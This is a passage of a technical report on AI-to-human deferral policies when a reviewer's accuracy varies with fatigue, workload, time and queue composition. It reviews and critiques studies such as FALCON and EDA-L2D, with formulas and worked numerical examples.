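With straight lines like these, a simple formula separates the two situations. Let $d$ be the fresh reviewer's advantage on the hardest case, $b$ the rise in the AI's accuracy from one case to the next, and $s$ the fall in the reviewer's accuracy per deferred case. Deferring $n$ cases gains about $dn - (b/2 + s)n^2$ correct decisions. The best number is $d/(b+2s)$, while the fixed rule defers $d/b$. Substituting both into the formula for the gain gives

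$$\text{share of the best possible gain that the fixed rule loses} = \left(\frac{2s}{b}\right)^2.$$

If the reviewer's accuracy falls a tenth as fast as the AI's rises, the fixed rule loses only 4 percent of the possible gain. At a quarter as fast it loses 25 percent, and at half as fast it does no better than the AI alone. So a manager can't tell whether load matters just from how much human accuracy falls. If the AI's accuracy rises steeply along the ranking, the fixed rule defers somewhat too many cases, but this adds only a few on which the AI was much better. If it rises slowly, the same fall in human accuracy means the fixed rule defers far too many.

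### Tiredness that builds up

In the example, a heavy load lowered accuracy on every case of the day, as haste would. Tiredness instead builds up, so the reviewer is fresh for the first case no matter how many follow. Suppose she loses 0.05 points of accuracy after each case and doesn't recover until the next day. Deferring a case early in the day then lowers her accuracy on every case she reviews later, while deferring the last one doesn't affect the others.

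The best policy then compares the AI's accuracy with the accuracy the reviewer will have at the end of the day, even for the first case in the morning. An extra deferral at any hour adds one review to her day, so the system gains her accuracy on that last review. With the same AI as before, the best policy defers 389 cases and gains 68 correct decisions.

A policy that always uses the reviewer's current accuracy defers too many cases in the morning. If the cases arrive in random order, it defers about 500 and gets 56 more cases right than the AI alone, which is more than four-fifths of the best possible gain. The fixed rule gets 38 fewer right than the AI alone. Tracking the reviewer's accuracy as she tires may therefore bring most of the benefit, without any forecast of her future workload.

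Zhang and colleagues use curves on which people's accuracy first rises as they settle into a task and then falls. On such curves, early deferrals can raise accuracy on later cases. A policy that considers one extra case at a time might stop before it reaches the part of the curve where accuracy is higher, so it should compare the total gain at several numbers of deferred cases.

### Accuracy that follows the clock

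If accuracy depends only on the time of day, the standard rule still works with the reviewer's accuracy at that hour. Mou and colleagues point out in an appendix that adapting to the hour changes the decision about a case only if the human and AI accuracies cross. The reviewer must be more likely than the AI to get that case right at one time, and less likely at another:

$$P_{t_1}(M = Y \mid x) < \max_y P(Y=y \mid x) < P_{t_2}(M = Y \mid x).$$

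Suppose a reviewer's accuracy on every case falls steadily from 95 to 85 percent over a shift. The best choice between her and the AI then changes during the shift only for cases on which the AI's accuracy is between 85 and 95 percent. A case on which the AI is right 80 percent of the time should always go to her, for example, and one on which it is right 97 percent of the time never should. If the AI's accuracy on the cases in between is spread evenly over that range, a rule that uses her current accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points more accurate on them than a rule that uses her average of 90 percent. If they make up a fifth of all cases, the whole system gains less than 0.1 points.

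Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's working week. They first scaled her accuracy to vary between 69.5 and 88.5 percent, a range based on real radiologists. This variation was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they multiplied the fluctuations in her accuracy within each day by three or six and doubled the differences between days.

When a reviewer's accuracy falls with load, the best policy can be to defer only some cases, even if she is more accurate than the AI on every case at every load. Suppose an AI is right 70 percent of the time on each of 1,000 cases, while the reviewer's accuracy falls linearly from 95 percent when she is fresh to 75 percent if she gets them all. Deferring all 1,000 gains 50 correct decisions over using the AI alone, but deferring 625 gains 78, because she is then right 82.5 percent of the time.

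### Cases that differ in effort and importance

Real cases take different amounts of effort, and some errors cost more than others. Suppose that case $x$ takes $w_x$ units of effort, that an error on it costs $c_x$, and that the reviewer's accuracy depends on her total load $L$, the sum of the effort for all her cases. If a single case adds little to that total, the policy should defer case $z$ when

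$$\frac{c_z\,\big[h(z,L) - a(z)\big]}{w_z} \;>\; p, \qquad \text{where } p = -\sum_{x \in T} c_x\, \frac{\partial h(x,L)}{\partial L}.$$

The left side is the expected harm that deferring the case prevents per unit of effort. The right side, $p$, is the harm that a unit of effort does to the reviewer's other cases. Suppose every error does one unit of harm and $p$ is 0.065. A case that takes two units of effort should then be deferred only if the reviewer's accuracy is more than 13 percentage points higher than the AI's, while a case that takes one unit needs an advantage of more than 6.5 points. The system should therefore leave a two-unit case with a 12-point advantage to the AI and defer a one-unit case with an 8-point advantage.

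If misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, the numerator becomes the expected harm from the AI's decision minus the expected harm from the reviewer's. This matters when load changes the reviewer's decision threshold, as seems to happen in long batches of mammograms, because her errors can then do more harm overall even as her accuracy rises. A policy that considered only load's effect on accuracy would then defer more cases to her when it should defer fewer.

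The penalty for deferring is the same for every case, so the system can judge each case separately if it knows the penalty. A cap on total effort gives the same result if it is set at the right level, but the two policies differ when conditions change. On a day with many hard cases, the system defers more of them under a penalty, with some loss of accuracy, while a cap prevents it from deferring some cases where the reviewer has a large advantage.

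### Queues whose mix changes accuracy

A deferral rule that judges each case separately no longer works when reviewers' accuracy depends on the mix of cases in their queue. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that ordinary deferral methods can change this mix a great deal. They trained three methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.2 percent showed a collapsed lung, and let each defer a tenth of the test images. The methods deferred between 38 and 48 percent of the test images that showed a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test set as in the training set, these images would have made up 12 to 16 percent of those deferred.

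Pesenti and colleagues then tested how an uneven queue affects people. They asked 226 volunteers to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, and in the other two groups 90 percent of the images were of one type. The volunteers didn't know the mix and never learned whether they were right. Average accuracy was 75 percent in the balanced group and 65 and 66 percent in the other two.

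Volunteers did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common. They recognised 79 percent of smooth galaxies when 10 percent of the images were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 62 percent when 90 percent were. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect in visual searches. Unlike airport screeners, who look for threats and expect to find few, these volunteers weren't searching for a target and had no reason to expect one type to be rare.

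The published averages suggest that the volunteers expected a fairly even split between smooth and non-smooth galaxies. They called about 57 percent of the images smooth when 90 percent were, and about 40 percent smooth when 10 percent were. They told the two types apart about equally well in every group, with the average of their accuracy on smooth and non-smooth galaxies between 72 and 75 percent. Most of the loss came from where they set the threshold for calling a galaxy smooth, and telling them the proportion of smooth galaxies might have prevented it.

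Pesenti and colleagues suggest that long runs of the same answer made volunteers doubt themselves and switch wrongly. In the uneven groups, switches were less often correct after longer runs. But this could happen without self-doubt. Long runs are mostly of the common answer, so a switch after one is usually to the rare answer, which is usually wrong in such a queue. The differences in accuracy between the groups are stronger evidence than the pattern of switches.

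An invented example shows why a policy must consider such cases together. Suppose 100 cases each have a 72 percent chance of being positive, and another 100 each have a 28 percent chance. The AI's best answer is right 72 percent of the time in both groups. The reviewer's accuracy is 75 percent when half of her queue is positive, and falls linearly to 65 percent as the queue becomes 90 percent positive or 90 percent negative.

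| What the policy defers | Expected prevalence | Reviewer's accuracy | Correct decisions compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first group | 72% | 69.5% | 2.5 fewer |
| Only the second group | 28% | 69.5% | 2.5 fewer |
| Both groups | 50% | 75% | 6 more |

Deferring both groups helps, even though deferring either one alone does harm. A policy that evaluates the groups one at a time would therefore defer neither. No fixed penalty per deferred case solves this, because deferring each group lowers accuracy in one queue and raises it in another.

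A system can't check every possible set of cases to defer, since 1,000 cases have about $10^{301}$ subsets. But if the reviewer's accuracy depends only on the number of deferred cases and their prevalence, the system can search over those two figures instead. For each combination, it calculates the reviewer's accuracy and finds the best set of cases with that size and expected prevalence. It then picks the combination with the highest total. It is hard to know how accuracy depends on prevalence, because even the direction of the effect on rare cases differs between visual searches and the galaxy task.

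### Less thorough reviews when the queue is long

A reviewer may also become less accurate under load because she sensibly checks less. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, studied a provider who runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. The best strategy is to keep testing while her belief about the customer lies within an interval of uncertainty. This interval shrinks as the queue grows, so she stops testing on weaker evidence.

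Suppose each test is right 80 percent of the time and the two possible diagnoses are equally likely at first. A provider who stops when one diagnosis leads by three results needs an average of 4.8 tests and is right 98.5 percent of the time. If she stops at a lead of two, she needs only 2.9 tests and is right 94 percent of the time. She can then see about 65 percent more customers, but she makes four times as many errors per customer.

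With a queue, the initial odds also affect how long she should keep testing. Alizamir and colleagues found that she should sometimes choose one diagnosis even though the test results favour the other. For example, a single result might go against a diagnosis that was very likely to begin with. She would test again if nobody were waiting, but with a long queue it may be better to accept the likelier diagnosis and move on.

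People adjust to queue length less than this theory recommends. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, decision makers stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long. They made more errors and kept others waiting longer than necessary. A designer who assumed ideal behaviour when setting a deferral policy would therefore overestimate how much accuracy falls as the queue grows, and underestimate the delay.

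Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a similar idea to people who check work drafted by an AI. Let $\pi$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, $K$ the cost of an error that escapes, $\kappa$ the rate at which checking removes errors, and $\theta$ the cost of using an hour of her time while other work waits. The best checking time is

$$r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\max\left\{0,\; \log\frac{\kappa K \pi}{\theta}\right\}.$$

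She should skip any draft whose risk is below $\theta/(\kappa K)$. A longer queue raises $\theta$, so she checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. Checking also lengthens the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of $\theta$ at which checking time and queue length are consistent.

In their example, drafts arrive at the same rate in two workplaces, but risky ones are more common in the second. In this model, a reviewer checks every draft whose risk of error is above a threshold and stops when the remaining risk falls to that threshold. The threshold is about 11 percent in the first workplace and 33 percent in the second. A draft with a 50 percent chance of error therefore gets about 46 minutes of checking in the first and 13 in the second. The chance that an error escapes from that draft is three times as high in the second workplace, although the reviewer is just as skilled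 and the draft is no harder.

A deferral policy that sends people only the difficult cases produces a similar change, but it also reduces the number of cases, which has the opposite effect. If a fifth fewer drafts arrived in the second workplace, the cost of an hour would fall by about 70 percent as long as reviewers kept checking as before, and by less once they used the spare time to check more. Removing easy cases therefore makes reviews more thorough only if it frees more time than the harder mix takes up.

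Forcing reviewers to be thorough would not solve this problem without more staff, because the queue would grow. Cutting reviews short also creates more work later, because the errors that escape return to the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo note that more than one level of congestion can be self-consistent, so the same team with the same incoming work might keep a short queue and check carefully, or have a long queue and check little. In their example, Bartolucci and Vivo always choose the least congested solution, and their model doesn't show how a team would get from one state to the other.

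### Letting a reviewer rest while work waits

A deferral policy usually controls which cases reach a reviewer, but a system can also control when they do. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, modelled an operator whose speed depends on how busy she has recently been. Her state in the model rises towards 1 while she works and falls towards 0 while she rests, and she is slow when it is very low, as if bored, or very high. They proved that the system can handle the highest possible rate of incoming work without a growing backlog by giving her the next task only when her state is below a fixed threshold and letting her rest otherwise, even if tasks are waiting.

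Rest can increase output because continuous work slows every task. Suppose an analyst who works 80 percent of the time needs six minutes per alert, and one who never stops needs nine. The first closes eight alerts an hour, including her breaks, and the second closes fewer than seven. The model covers only speed, but if accuracy changes in the same way, a system could improve accuracy by spacing out the cases it defers, without deferring fewer.

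Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, added a choice of how carefully to work. Careful work is worth more, but it takes longer and tires the operator faster, which slows her down on later tasks. Their system advises her to work carefully, work normally, rest or skip a task. The best choice depends on the queue length and her mental state. Under certain conditions, the best level of care changes at fixed queue lengths, which differ between mental states.

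In this model, tiredness slows careful work but never makes it less accurate. Quality suffers because the system instructs a tired operator with a long queue to take less care. The system also needs an estimate of the operator's mental state at every moment. Gupta and Srivastava suggest getting it from brain activity or eye movements, but they calculate the best policy as if the estimate were perfect.

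## Simulated tests of policies that track a tiring reviewer

Two deferral systems from 2026 estimate a reviewer's current accuracy without measuring her brain activity or eye movements. FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues released in April, counts the cases she has reviewed. EDA-L2D, from Mou and colleagues, uses how far she is into the session and, in one version, whether her recent answers were right. Both did better than ordinary deferral methods, but almost all the tests used simulated reviewers. The results therefore depend on whether real people tire the way the researchers assumed.

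### How FALCON works

FALCON's simulated reviewer improves as she settles in and then declines. After $\rho$ cases, her chance of being right is

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \leq \rho_1 \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1. \end{cases}$$

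The reviewer's performance starts at $w_0$, peaks after $\rho_1$ cases and then falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. The decline is halfway complete at $\rho_2$, and $k$ sets how steep it is. The simulator draws new values for every session.

One of the datasets is Cifar100, which contains small pictures in 100 categories, and each session has 200 images. With each setting at the middle of its range, the simulated reviewer starts at 80 percent accuracy and peaks at 90 percent after about 12 images. Her accuracy drops to 84 percent after 50 images and 51 percent after 100. The AI alone is right 65 percent of the time, so the reviewer's accuracy falls below the AI's average after about 78 images.

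The reviewer's workload counter rises only when the system defers a case, so each deferral affects her later accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state that later actions start from and the goal is to maximize total reward within set limits. The state is the current image plus the counter, the action is to defer or not, and each correct decision adds a reward of one.

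A neural network with a memory of the session chooses the action. It learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that led to more reward than expected. An early deferral that causes errors later earns less in total, so training accounts for the marginal load cost, but not in full, because future rewards lose 1 percent of their weight with each image. An error 100 images later counts about 37 percent as much as an error now.

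The designer also sets a lower limit $d_l$ and an upper limit $d_u$ on the share of cases deferred. If $J_r$ is the expected reward and $J_c$ the expected share deferred, training maximises

$$J_r - \lambda_u \max(0,\, J_c - d_u) - \lambda_l \max(0,\, d_l - J_c).$$

The penalty $\lambda_u$ grows while the policy defers too much, and $\lambda_l$ grows while it defers too little. For a coverage of about 40 percent, for example, Zhang and colleagues set the limits on the deferral rate at 0.55 and 0.65. Without a lower limit, a policy could stop deferring once the reviewer became less accurate than the AI. At a coverage of 20 percent, the reviewer in the example must review 160 images, about half of them after her accuracy has fallen below the AI's average.

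### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four deferral methods that ignore fatigue. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly its average accuracy in percent, with all coverage levels from 0 to 100 percent weighted equally.

| Dataset | Images | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | Small pictures in 100 categories | 74.01 | 71.01 |
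| Chaoyang | Colon tissue | 84.13 | 83.24 |
| Flickr10K | Photographs labelled by emotion | 64.40 | 63.26 |
| MiceBone | Microscope images of collagen fibres | 86.08 | 84.61 |

A further test on Cifar100 varied how fast the simulated reviewers tire. In the "sustained" setting, the reviewers' accuracy stays above 80 percent. Under normal fatigue it peaks after about 40 images and then declines gradually, and under rapid fatigue it drops from above 90 percent to below 50 percent within 80 images. The methods were trained either on the same kind of reviewers as in the test or on the wide range of reviewers from the main experiment.

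| Fatigue in the test | FALCON, same kind | Best rival, same kind | FALCON, wide range | Best rival, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained accuracy | 79.58 | 78.78 | 79.70 | 77.25 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.93 | 73.10 | 76.20 | 71.56 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.36 | 67.36 | 71.68 | 67.49 |

FALCON lost less than one point when tested with a kind of reviewer it had not trained on. But when the reviewer's accuracy was sustained, sharing the images between the AI and the reviewer was no better than letting one of them decide everything.

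For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues took the decline that Cowley and Gale reported for mammogram readers and applied it to the colon images. FALCON again did best. Although the decline was measured in people, the answers were still random draws. Zhang and colleagues also treated the original figures as accuracy, when they were recall rates.

### Why tiredness hardly matters at a fixed coverage

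These comparisons hold coverage constant, which removes most of the benefit of tracking tiredness. Suppose a policy defers exactly $D$ images in a session. The reviewer's first image gets accuracy $w(1)$, her second $w(2)$ and so on, whichever images they are and whenever they arrive. If $a(x)$ is the AI's chance of being right on image $x$, the expected number of correct decisions is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} w(j) \;+\; \sum_{x \text{ kept by the AI}} a(x).$$

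The first sum is the same for every policy that defers $D$ images. A policy can improve only the second sum, by deferring the images that the AI is most likely to get wrong, and choosing those images doesn't require information about how tired the reviewer is. Sparing her a hard image late in the session doesn't help, because the policy has to defer an easier one instead and she makes just as many errors in total.

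Tracking could still help a little by evening out the number of deferrals per session, since the limits apply only to the average. If a fixed rule defers an average of 100 out of 200 images and the images come in random order, the number deferred in a session typically differs from 100 by about seven. For the mid-range reviewer, this variation lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. FALCON's lead on Cifar100 is three points, so most of it must come from the images the AI keeps. Either FALCON's AI is more accurate than its rivals', or FALCON is better at finding the images its AI would get wrong.

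FALCON's lead over rival methods grows with fatigue, from 0.8 to 5.0 points, when every method trains on the kind of reviewer it will face. The rivals' training may explain this. They learned from complete simulated sessions, apparently as if the reviewer had judged every image, so the faster she tired, the less her answers in training resembled those she would give when sharing a session with the AI.

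Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the source of the gain by adding FALCON's type of memory to one of the standard methods. This improved results at high coverage but worsened them at low coverage, and FALCON beat both versions everywhere. They attribute FALCON's advantage to combining memory with a model of fatigue. However, the modified method kept its standard training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracking fatigue from that of reinforcement learning. A better test would remove FALCON's workload counter and leave its training unchanged.

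When reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows, the most important decision is how many cases to defer, and FALCON's designer makes it before training starts. The designer could try several coverage levels in simulation and keep the most accurate, but could do the same with any competing method.

### Reviewers who err at random and never rest

In FALCON's simulator, an image that is hard for the AI is no harder for the reviewer. This makes deferral look better than it would on real cases that are hard for both. The simulator also puts some competing methods at a disadvantage. EA-L2D, for example, estimates how good each reviewer is at each category, but the simulated reviewers are equally good at all of them.

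Every review also adds one to the counter, although some cases take more effort than others. In the German screening study, scans without a "normal" tag took about 1.7 times as long to read as those with one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to let tiredness depend on the case.

The reviewer recovers only between sessions, so waiting while the AI decides the next 50 images doesn't help her. Zhang and colleagues left out recovery within sessions to isolate the effect of deferral. As a result, FALCON can't learn to give her breaks, even though a half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's volunteers.

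The decline is also steep. The mid-range reviewer on Cifar100 loses up to 0.84 percentage points of accuracy with each image, about 350 times the 0.0024 points per examination that the neuroradiology data suggest. Load may not be the cause of even that smaller decline.

### How EDA-L2D learns a reviewer's timetable

Mou and colleagues start from a standard deferral model, which has one output for each possible answer and another for deferring, and chooses the highest. Training raises the output for the correct answer. Whenever the reviewer was right, it also raises the output for deferring. If $h_t(x)$ is the reviewer's chance of being right at time $t$, ideal training would give the outputs

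$$\frac{P(Y=y \mid x)}{1 + h_t(x)} \;\text{ for each answer } y, \qquad \frac{h_t(x)}{1+h_t(x)} \;\text{ for deferring.}$$

All the outputs have the same denominator, so choosing the highest is the same as applying the standard rule with the reviewer's current accuracy. In the example of the transfer to a new account, the AI's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the analyst has an 80 percent chance of being right, the outputs are 0.33 for the AI's answer and 0.44 for deferring, so the system defers. If her chance has fallen to 55 percent, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.35, so the AI decides.

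EDA-L2D has two versions. The first has a separate deferral output for each position in the session, so it learns when in the session to rely on the reviewer. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries information from case to case and takes as input whether the reviewer's last answer was right. During training, this input is available for every case. In use, it is available only for deferred cases, so the network keeps using the last known result between deferrals.

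In both versions the reviewer's accuracy follows the clock, whatever the system defers, so EDA-L2D has no marginal load cost to learn.

### Three annotators out of 2,571

The first test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with reviewers modelled on real people. Their accuracy curves came from CIFAR-10H, a collection of human answers described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Each of 2,571 online workers classified 200 images in about 15 minutes, for $1.50. Every 20 images, the workers saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 14 who got fewer than three quarters of these right.

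Mou and colleagues looked for workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first hundred images to the second. They found 18, or 0.7 percent of the total, and half of these had failed the attention checks. From the 18 they chose three with clear patterns:

- Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. This person passed only six of ten attention checks, too few to stay in the original analysis.
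- Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15 percent between images 100 and 120 and then recovered.
- Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so the images were not unusually hard. The sudden drops look more like lapses of attention than gradual fatigue over a long shift.

Mou and colleagues smoothed each record into a 50-step curve and simulated a reviewer who followed it. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system, including the images the AI decided.

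| Deferral method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model that ignores time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| EDA-L2D, separate output per step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| EDA-L2D, recurrent | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| EDA-L2D, recurrent, no feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The gains range from 0.9 to 3.5 points. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's answers lowered the recurrent version's performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from learning in advance when this particular reviewer would do badly.

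That would be hard to repeat at work, because each curve records only one session by one person. A bank might learn that an analyst slows down before lunch, since it can observe her before lunch every day. There is no evidence that annotator 454 would stop paying attention at the same point in another session.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers in place of simulated ones. The recurrent version beat the standard model by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be chance. The replay is a useful check because real people, unlike the simulated reviewers, find some images harder than others. But it doesn't test whether the system can predict a new session, because the same 200 answers had produced the curve that the system trained on.

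### When the reviewer departs from the pattern

In one of several further tests that changed the reviewer after training, Mou and colleagues lowered her accuracy by 15 points for five steps. During those steps, the recurrent version's lead over the standard model shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for annotator 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for annotator 54. Feedback became more useful, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points, because it was the only sign of the change.

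Feedback helped less when it was late than when it was incomplete or sometimes wrong. For annotator 454, feedback normally added 0.36 points. It added 0.15 when it arrived only every ten steps, compared with 0.25 when only a quarter of the results arrived and 0.27 when 30 percent of them were wrong. In fraud review, a bank may not learn for weeks that an analyst cleared a fraudulent payment, and by then the result can't be used to judge how tired she is now.

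Another test ran the session for ten more steps than in training. When annotator 54's accuracy was ten points lower in those extra steps, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the standard model. The simpler version, with separate outputs, reused its last output for the extra steps and stayed slightly ahead of the standard model.

### A radiologist's week, amplified

Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist whose accuracy in reading chest X-rays rises and falls over a working week. They took the timing of these changes from Vosshenrich's study of the wording of trainees' reports. They used two curves, one based on a general group of trainees and the other on a group in the emergency department. The system had to detect 14 findings, such as fractures, and could defer each one separately.

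Mou and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, averaged over findings and times. With a separate model for each weekday, EDA-L2D raised this average from 0.792 to 0.837 on the general curve and from 0.774 to 0.807 on the emergency curve. A single model for the whole week raised the average about as much when it had separate outputs for each step, and somewhat less when it used the recurrent network.

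These gains depend on the amplified swings in accuracy described earlier. On the general curve, the radiologist's accuracy ranges from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 100 percent. EDA-L2D scored close to 1 on some difficult findings at the hours when she was most accurate. No real radiologist goes from perfect accuracy on Monday morning to guessing later in the week, and Mou and colleagues call this a stress test.

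The version before amplification is more informative about radiology, although it varied too little to change what the system should defer. Even its range was probably too wide for tiredness alone, because Mou and colleagues based the difference between a reviewer's good and bad hours on the difference in accuracy between an easy finding and a hard one. The lower end, 69.5 percent, is one radiologist's accuracy at detecting consolidation, an opaque area of lung, and the upper end, 88.5 percent, is the accuracy for fluid around the lungs.

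A final set of tests, on hateful and offensive tweets, used three invented curves of reviewer accuracy, one of which fell from 100 to 55 percent within ten tweets. The recurrent version gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points. Mou and colleagues chose every curve to cross the AI's own accuracy of about 88 percent, the condition under which adapting to time can help.

### Learning only from deferred cases

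A system that tracks a reviewer's results gets no new information about her while it isn't deferring cases to her. Suppose an AI has an 85 percent chance of being right on any case and a tired reviewer has a 65 percent chance, so the system stops sending her cases. She takes a break, and her accuracy recovers to 95 percent. The system has no new answers from her, so its estimate stays at 65 percent, and the AI keeps deciding cases that she would be more likely to get right. Mou and colleagues point out this problem and suggest occasionally deferring a case to check her accuracy.

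To check whether the reviewer has recovered, the system in this example could defer one case in 20 at random, but this would lower overall accuracy by one percentage point while she is tired. Once she has recovered, the system needs about 100 cases to collect five answers from her. If all five are correct, it has fairly good evidence that she has recovered, because five correct answers in a row are almost seven times as likely when she is rested as when she is tired. If reviewing tires her, each check also delays her recovery or lowers her accuracy on later cases.

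*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds random checks into the policy. In the general version of the method, the system acts at random on at most half of the first cases, on 10 percent by the thousandth case and on 1 percent by the millionth. Under certain conditions, the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed rule of the same type shrinks towards zero. But the random choice includes every possible answer as well as every available reviewer, so a system used in a hospital would sometimes give a random diagnosis. A hospital could more easily accept random deferrals to a person.

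Another approach is to learn about one expert from the others. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that makes forecasts and can pay for an expert's forecast instead. It learns how the experts' forecasts move together from past records of all of them. In the simplest case, if two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, seeing one reduces the variance of the system's estimate of the other by 36 percent. If a whole team of analysts got tired after lunch, one analyst's errors would likewise be evidence about her colleagues. Her errors would be much weaker evidence about them if her tiredness came from her own long queue.

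Both methods assume that consulting an expert doesn't change how good the expert is. Mathematicians distinguish between change caused by use and change over time in bandit problems, where someone repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the payoff of the one chosen. An option's value changes only when someone uses it in a "rested" bandit, but changes with time regardless of use in a "restless" one. The accuracy of FALCON's reviewer changes in the first way, and that of EDA-L2D's reviewer in the second.

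*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that does almost as well as possible whether values fall with use or with time, provided that they never rise. The paper also proves that no method can do well in every case when both kinds of decline occur together. Suppose one analyst tires only from the cases she reviews, while another gets sleepier by the hour whether she works or not. It may be best to use the sleepy analyst now and save the other for later, even if the other is currently better. Whether this is the right choice depends on how fast the other analyst would tire, which the system can measure only by giving her cases. In the worst case, any method loses at least about one correct decision in eight compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the future. The problem should be easier with real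 reviewers, because past records can show roughly how fast people tire.

Recovery makes the problem even harder, because a method can no longer assume that a reviewer is at most as good as when it last consulted her. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) models options whose value depends on the time since they were last used, which could represent rest. Applied directly to a reviewer, the model would be too simple, because it would treat her as equally fresh five minutes after her last case whether she had just done five cases or a hundred.

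### Records of reviewers' mistakes

A system that tracks a reviewer's accuracy has to record when she was right and wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only to decide whether to defer a case. They also warn that a system takes over more cases when it judges a reviewer unreliable, so fewer people are checking whether the AI is making mistakes. They want reviewers to be able to override the system.

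The simulation results suggest that a less intrusive system might perform nearly as well. When the reviewer followed a known pattern, the recurrent version did almost as well without feedback on individual answers. If a team's accuracy changes in a regular way over the day, an employer could estimate that pattern from pooled, anonymous records. Individual feedback was more useful when a reviewer had an unexpected bad spell, but a worker would have most reason to keep records of those spells from her manager.
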